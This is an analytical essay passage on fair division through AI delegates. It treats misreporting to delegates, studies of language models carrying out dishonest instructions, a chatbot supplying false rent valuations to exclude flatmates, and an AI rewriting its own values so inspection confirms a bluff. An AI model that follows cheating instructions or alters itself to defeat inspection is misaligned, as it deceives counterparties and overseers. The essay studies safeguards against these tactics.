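Let o_i be the objective of party i's delegate, and suppose everyone can read it. A division rule f takes all the objectives and gives party i the share f_i(o_1, ..., o_n). If the party's own valuation is v_i, what it gets is

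v_i(f_i(o_1, ..., o_n)).

This is what the party would get if there were no delegates and it reported o_i to the rule itself. Choosing a delegate's objective is therefore equivalent to choosing what to report. If parties may send delegates with any objective, and f is deterministic and proportional, Bu and colleagues' theorem implies that for some valuations, some party gains by sending an unfaithful delegate.

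This also holds if the delegates negotiate freely instead of following a written rule, provided that the result depends predictably on their objectives. If a failed negotiation means splitting every region equally, no delegate will accept less than a proportional share by its own objective, so the outcome is proportional in the sense the theorem requires. Giving the delegates cleverer ways to bargain doesn't help, since the principals can anticipate the results and choose their delegates' objectives accordingly.

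The theorem covers only parties that can misstate both where value changes and how much they value each part. It shows that someone can gain in some situation, but not that such gains are large or common. It also assumes that each principal cares only about its share, that the delegate has no further role after the division, and that a party can give its delegate any objective. Under partial verification, where inspectors reject delegates that differ from their principals by more than five points, A's best undetected distortion is worth only 2.5 points.

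Under a truthful mechanism, a principal does best with a faithful delegate, because no other report could get the principal more. But such a mechanism doesn't need inspectable delegates, since the principals could report to it themselves. The same is true of randomized rules under which honest reporting gives the best result on average.

If the parties can't remove the temptation to send a distorted delegate, they can choose a rule that limits it. *Lying in negotiations*, an online essay on bargaining between parties who can't see each other's preferences, suggests looking for the solution that minimizes the returns to lying and maximizes the gains from trade. These aims can conflict. Splitting every region equally removes any gain from lying but also gives up all the gains from trade. Switching from one fair rule to another may only change who is tempted. When the other side is honest, distorting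 their delegates can gain A 11.0 points and B 5.7 under adjusted winner, compared with nothing for A and 13.8 for B under the product rule.

The essay adds that people who bargain repeatedly can punish those who exploit others' ignorance, for example by trusting them less next time. That protection is weak if the parties divide most of the reachable universe only once.

### Honesty towards one's own delegate

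A delegate needs some description of A before it can misrepresent A to B. Whether A has reason to describe itself honestly depends on what the delegate does with the description.

| Kind of delegate | What A tells it | What it reports | A's true points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to shade for A | 70/30 | 51/49 | 69.3 |
| Must report what A tells it | 70/30 | 70/30 | 58.3 |
| Must report what A tells it | 51/49 | 51/49 | 69.3 |

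A delegate that does whatever is best for A will lie for A when that helps, so A can describe itself to the delegate truthfully. If the delegate has to be honest, A can gain from lying only by misdescribing itself to the delegate. The most A can gain this way is the best result it could steer the delegate towards minus the result it gets from an honest description. In the example, this is 69.3 − 58.3, or about 11 points.

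This creates a problem for safeguards placed on delegates. A safeguard that stops the delegate from shading costs A 11 points if A describes itself honestly. If some false description would still produce the better result, A will want to use that description. A safeguard therefore can't do all three of the following at once:

- keep an honest A's delegate from getting the best result within its reach,
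- leave that result within reach of some other description,
- keep an honest description in A's interest.

So in fair division, requiring delegates to be honest isn't enough. The parties also have to ensure that no description A could give would win A nearly all of X. For example, the delegate could ignore A's description and estimate A's valuation from its past choices. But A could then select which choices the delegate sees, so the parties would also have to agree on the record of choices it uses.

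### How people instruct machines when cheating pays

People who dislike being dishonest may avoid a dishonest strategy even if it would benefit them in theory. Delegation could weaken that restraint by distancing the principal from the lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report for them.

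| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to state the lie explicitly. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

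The lowest figure needs some caution because the dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only the one for maximum accuracy as honest. Someone who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the share in the experiment. But the study's main findings also held when they measured the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

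The method of instruction also matters in fair division. A government might hesitate to write 51/49 into a delegate when its own files record 70/30. It might be more willing to train the delegate on selected speeches, or to tell it to get a good deal. B could insist that A write down its points and have named officials sign them. In the experiment, though, even people who had to write explicit rules cheated more than those who reported in person.

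Language models were also more willing than people to carry out dishonest instructions. When principals asked in plain language for full cheating, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 60 percent in a tax evasion experiment and about 95 percent in the die roll experiment. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so the rates for current models could be very different. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's instructions. A similar ban in fair division would stop delegates from lying, but it wouldn't stop A from giving its delegate a false description.

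Principals may also get a dishonest delegate by choosing among existing ones. In another study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick agents based on their past die-roll reports, and people preferred the dishonest ones. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, principals in a sharing game tended to choose agents who would give away the least.

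Delegation can also make people less selfish. That later study found this effect when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a whole group risks losing its money unless members contribute enough. A generous delegate protects its principal in that game, whereas in fair division a principal gains from a delegate that misrepresents its preferences. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants let a language model decide for them 41 percent of the time when others couldn't tell, and payoffs were no lower than among people who knew they were dealing with a human. So delegation alone doesn't seem to cause the harm, but it becomes a problem when the principal profits from dishonesty and can shape or select the delegate.

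The experiments are only indirect evidence about A and B. The participants risked a few cents, had no rival trying to catch them, and mostly got machines to make false reports, whereas A's delegate reports its own objective truthfully. A government may also feel less guilt than an individual, or may fear exposure more.

### When a chatbot supplies the false valuations

Designers of fair division rules have sometimes hoped that users wouldn't know how to manipulate the rules. Verma and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *When AI Democratizes Exploitation*, argue that chatbots have removed the protection that this ignorance gave. They used Spliddit, a website that divides rent among flatmates. Each person states how much they would pay for each room, and the site looks for an envy-free assignment that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

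In one example, five people, A to E, share a flat with a total rent of $36. Verma and Unnikrishnan asked Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, how A, B and C could keep D and E out of the three best rooms. In response to this single request, the model explained the rule and supplied false values for A, B and C to enter. With these values, they got the three best rooms.

The following table shows whether they benefited. It gives each person's honest value for the room they received, minus the rent they paid, under all four schemes that Verma and Unnikrishnan tried.

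| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| A, B and C keep D and E out of the best rooms | $0.80 | −$0.20 | −$1.20 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| D and E retaliate with false values of their own | $1.40 | −$0.60 | $0.40 | $0.40 | −$0.60 |
| A, B, C and D secretly subsidize E | $1.00 | $0.00 | −$3.00 | −$2.00 | $3.00 |
| D and E try to reduce their rent | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | −$1.00 | −$3.00 |

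In the first scheme, A gains nothing, and B and C pay more for their rooms than the rooms are worth to them. D and E, whom Verma and Unnikrishnan call victims, are exactly as well off as before. In the last scheme, D and E pay less rent, $7.00 each instead of $9.20 and $8.20, but they get the two worst rooms and lose more in value than they save. The three honest flatmates each gain $1.20.

The study is good evidence that a chatbot can make manipulation easy, but much weaker evidence that it makes manipulation profitable. The model did what it was asked to do, which was only to keep D and E from getting the best rooms. A principal that gives its delegate a badly chosen goal can harm itself in the same way. Two parties dividing two regions face a simpler problem, and a current model would have little trouble finding the 51/49 report if A asked it to maximize A's true points.

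### Changing one's own values to pass inspection

An AI that bargains for itself has no separate delegate to distort, but it may be able to rewrite itself. Suppose it demands more territory and bluffs that anything less would make it furious. If the other side insists on inspecting it, the AI could change itself to make the claim true, and the inspection would then confirm it.

Merging doesn't avoid the problem, because either AI could change its utility function beforehand to get a larger share of the resources. The change is worthwhile if, judged by the AI's original goals, the extra resources are worth more than what it loses by no longer having those goals.

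One reply is that the parties should rely on each AI's original values instead of its current ones, even when they can read the current ones perfectly. They should try to establish those original values from records of the AI's training and past behaviour. A very advanced AI might also be able to infer another's original goals from historical knowledge and simulations. If so, neither AI would gain much by rewriting itself.

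This reply addresses the right problem, because it changes which valuation the rule uses. But it may be too optimistic about prediction. If AIs become better at detecting deception, they probably also become better at deceiving, so it isn't clear that an AI could predict the goals of a rival as intelligent as itself. The rival's behaviour from when it was less capable may be easier to interpret, but if that behaviour later changed, an observer would have to decide whether the rival's values had changed or whether it had learned to hide them.

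Another reply is that AIs might learn to reveal their internal workings to each other under agreed conditions. AIs that could do this would have no need to deceive, because mutual openness would get both sides a better deal. Openness solves the problem of AIs that hide their values, but it doesn't help against an AI that has changed its values and so has nothing to hide.

Inspection also pressures parties that don't want to cheat to simplify their objectives. Simple objectives are easier to inspect, and AIs with explicit utility functions may merge or join coalitions more easily. A party with complicated or unsettled values might therefore adopt a simpler objective, or send a delegate that has one, before it understands what it wants. Countries face a milder version of this problem. A dictator can trade the country's support for a personal seat on a powerful council, while a democracy has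 to decide whose interests its representative would serve.

This pressure may be manageable. Few parties want simpler values for their own sake, so parties have reason to agree not to compete in this way. A delegate could also have the simple objective of securing resources for its principal, who could decide later how to use them. However, the delegate would still need to know while bargaining how much X is worth to its principal compared with Y, and this objective doesn't include that information.

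### Training records

If A might have built its delegate to misrepresent A, B can ask how A built the delegate. A useful record would include every version of the objective, the data about A that the engineers used or left out, the delegates they rejected, and the date when A learned B's valuation. It would show whether A had started with 70/30 and changed it to 51/49 the week after its spies obtained B's files, or had built ten delegates and kept the one that got the best deal.

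Such records are currently hard to verify. According to *Verifiable training of AI models*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, an auditor can't be sure that a model's weights came from the data and code its developer claims, because training generally can't be repeated with exactly the same result. A could train one delegate on honest records and send another. The institute adds that developers can design models to do well on particular tests and behave differently in use.

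Monitoring the computers during training might help. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a system for monitoring AI computing between parties that don't trust each other. The system would disclose only information the parties had agreed on in advance, and confidential data would never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. The system is still being designed, and the paper invites readers to find flaws in it before laboratory testing. For fair division, A and B would have to agree to let the system disclose the data about A's preferences, which may be the information A most wants to protect.

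Even a perfect training record can show that A changed its delegate's objective but not that the original objective matched A's true preferences. If A decides to use 51/49 before monitoring starts, the record will show only that A specified 51/49 and built a delegate to match. A party that truly values the regions at 51/49 would have an identical record.

Records would also have to be quite reliable to deter A. If a record revealed a distorted delegate half the time, and a party that was caught received half of each region, A would still average more points by distorting its delegate (59.7) than by sending a faithful one (58.3).

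Records should work better for AIs that bargain for themselves, because an AI's values come from its training and a full record of that training covers their origin. A human government's wants have a much longer history, mostly outside any monitored facility. But an AI's developers may also have expected a division and trained it to want whatever would win the most. The AI would then never have had other values for the record to reveal, and B would need to find out what the developers wanted.

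### Fixing objectives before the stakes are known

A would find it harder to choose a useful distortion if it had to fix its delegate's objective before learning B's valuation. The next table shows what A would get on average, assuming that B's delegate is faithful and the parties use adjusted winner.

| What A knows about B's valuation | Faithful delegate (70/30) | Delegate at 51/49 | Best delegate for A |
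|---|---|---|---|
| It is 50/50 | 58.3 | 69.3 | 69.3, at 51/49 |
| It is equally likely to be 50/50 or 80/20 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 57.9, at 51/49 |
| Any split from 0/100 to 100/0 is equally likely | 62.1 | 60.0 | 62.7, at about 63/37 |

When A knows nothing about B, a 51/49 delegate does worse than a faithful one. A can still gain by making its delegate slightly more moderate than itself, but only about 0.6 points instead of 11. The rule is still not truthful, but in this example A's ignorance removes almost all of the incentive to misrepresent itself, which is much more than most audits could do, and nobody has to interpret a neural network.

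Rival powers are unlikely to be that ignorant of each other, and A can again gain about 2 points even if it can only narrow B's valuation to two possibilities. The parties could do better by fixing their objectives before anyone surveys the regions. A would then commit to how much it values bright stars, heavy elements and empty space, and a joint survey would later convert these values into points for X and Y. A might know that B cares more about heavy elements, but it wouldn't know which region had more of them.

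This arrangement also lets a delegate learn new facts without changing its values. If the survey finds more heavy elements in Y, each party's points change according to a formula that party has already fixed. But a party that sincerely changes its mind about what matters would be stuck with its old objective, and this problem gets worse the earlier the parties commit.

The parties would also have to use sealed commitments, since a party that published its objective early would gain the first mover's advantage.

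### Leaving the delegate in charge of the share

A may gain from a distorted delegate partly because it can dismiss the delegate after the division. If the delegate instead kept permanent control of A's share, it would manage the share by its own objective, and A would bear the consequences.

A 51/49 delegate would give up 1 percent of X for slightly more than 1.04 percent of Y. A itself would want more than 2.33 percent, because X is worth 70 points to it and Y only 30. The delegate would accept any trade between these two rates, and A would lose value. Distorting the delegate stops being worthwhile once such trades reduce the value of A's share by about 16 percent, from 69.3 points back to 58.3.

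Whether A loses that much depends on who else is trading. B values the regions equally, so it won't willingly give more than 1 percent of Y for 1 percent of X, and the delegate won't accept so little. The two would never trade, and A would keep its gain. B could deliberately offer slightly more, but it would lose a little on each trade.

A third party could wipe out A's gain from the distortion just by trading for its own benefit. Suppose C owns regions like Y and values X and Y at 60/40. C would gain by giving 1.25 percent of Y for each 1 percent of X, and A's delegate would accept. A would lose about a third of a point for each 1 percent of X. If the delegate traded away a third of X on these terms, A would lose everything it had gained from the distortion. Permanent control therefore deters distortion much better when many parties with different tastes trade actively.

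The delegate's objective also matters less if it rarely has to choose between X and Y. A delegate that holds almost all of X and nothing else may manage X just as A would. But if it values the regions for what they contain, the distortion could also affect its decisions within X. A delegate that undervalues starlight might dismantle stars that A wanted to keep.

A would also look for ways around the arrangement. It could give the delegate an objective that changes to 70/30 after the division, but B's inspectors should notice this. It could persuade officials to replace the delegate later, so B would need a guarantee that nobody could replace it. A could also trade with its own delegate. If A separately owned regions like Y, it could buy X from the delegate for about 1.05 percent of Y per 1 percent of X and keep the difference in value. The agreement would have to prohibit such deals, including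 those made through other parties.

The greatest drawback is the risk to honest principals. Even a faithful delegate today might misunderstand its principal slightly, and nearly half of the agreements in Liu's experiment broke a duty to the principal. If an honest A's delegate mistakenly valued the regions at 65/35, it would accept 1.9 percent of Y for 1 percent of X, and A could never correct it. A principal that changed its mind on reflection could not tell its delegate. Most governments would probably refuse to give up a galaxy on these terms, with good reason.

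The parties could leave the delegate in charge only temporarily, for example for the first thousand years. This would limit the damage from honest mistakes, but A could then instruct its delegate to avoid trading until the period ended. B's inspectors would therefore have to check the delegate's patience as well as its points.

An AI that rewrites its own values permanently hands control to its new self, which keeps the share and uses it for the new values, with no principal left to take over. If it changes its values from 70/30 to 51/49, every trade the new self makes at the wrong rate is a loss by its original values. It could try to plan a change back, but an inspector who can read its code may find the plan. Self-modification is therefore less attractive than sending a temporary delegate, which still lets a human government misrepresent itself at a smaller loss.
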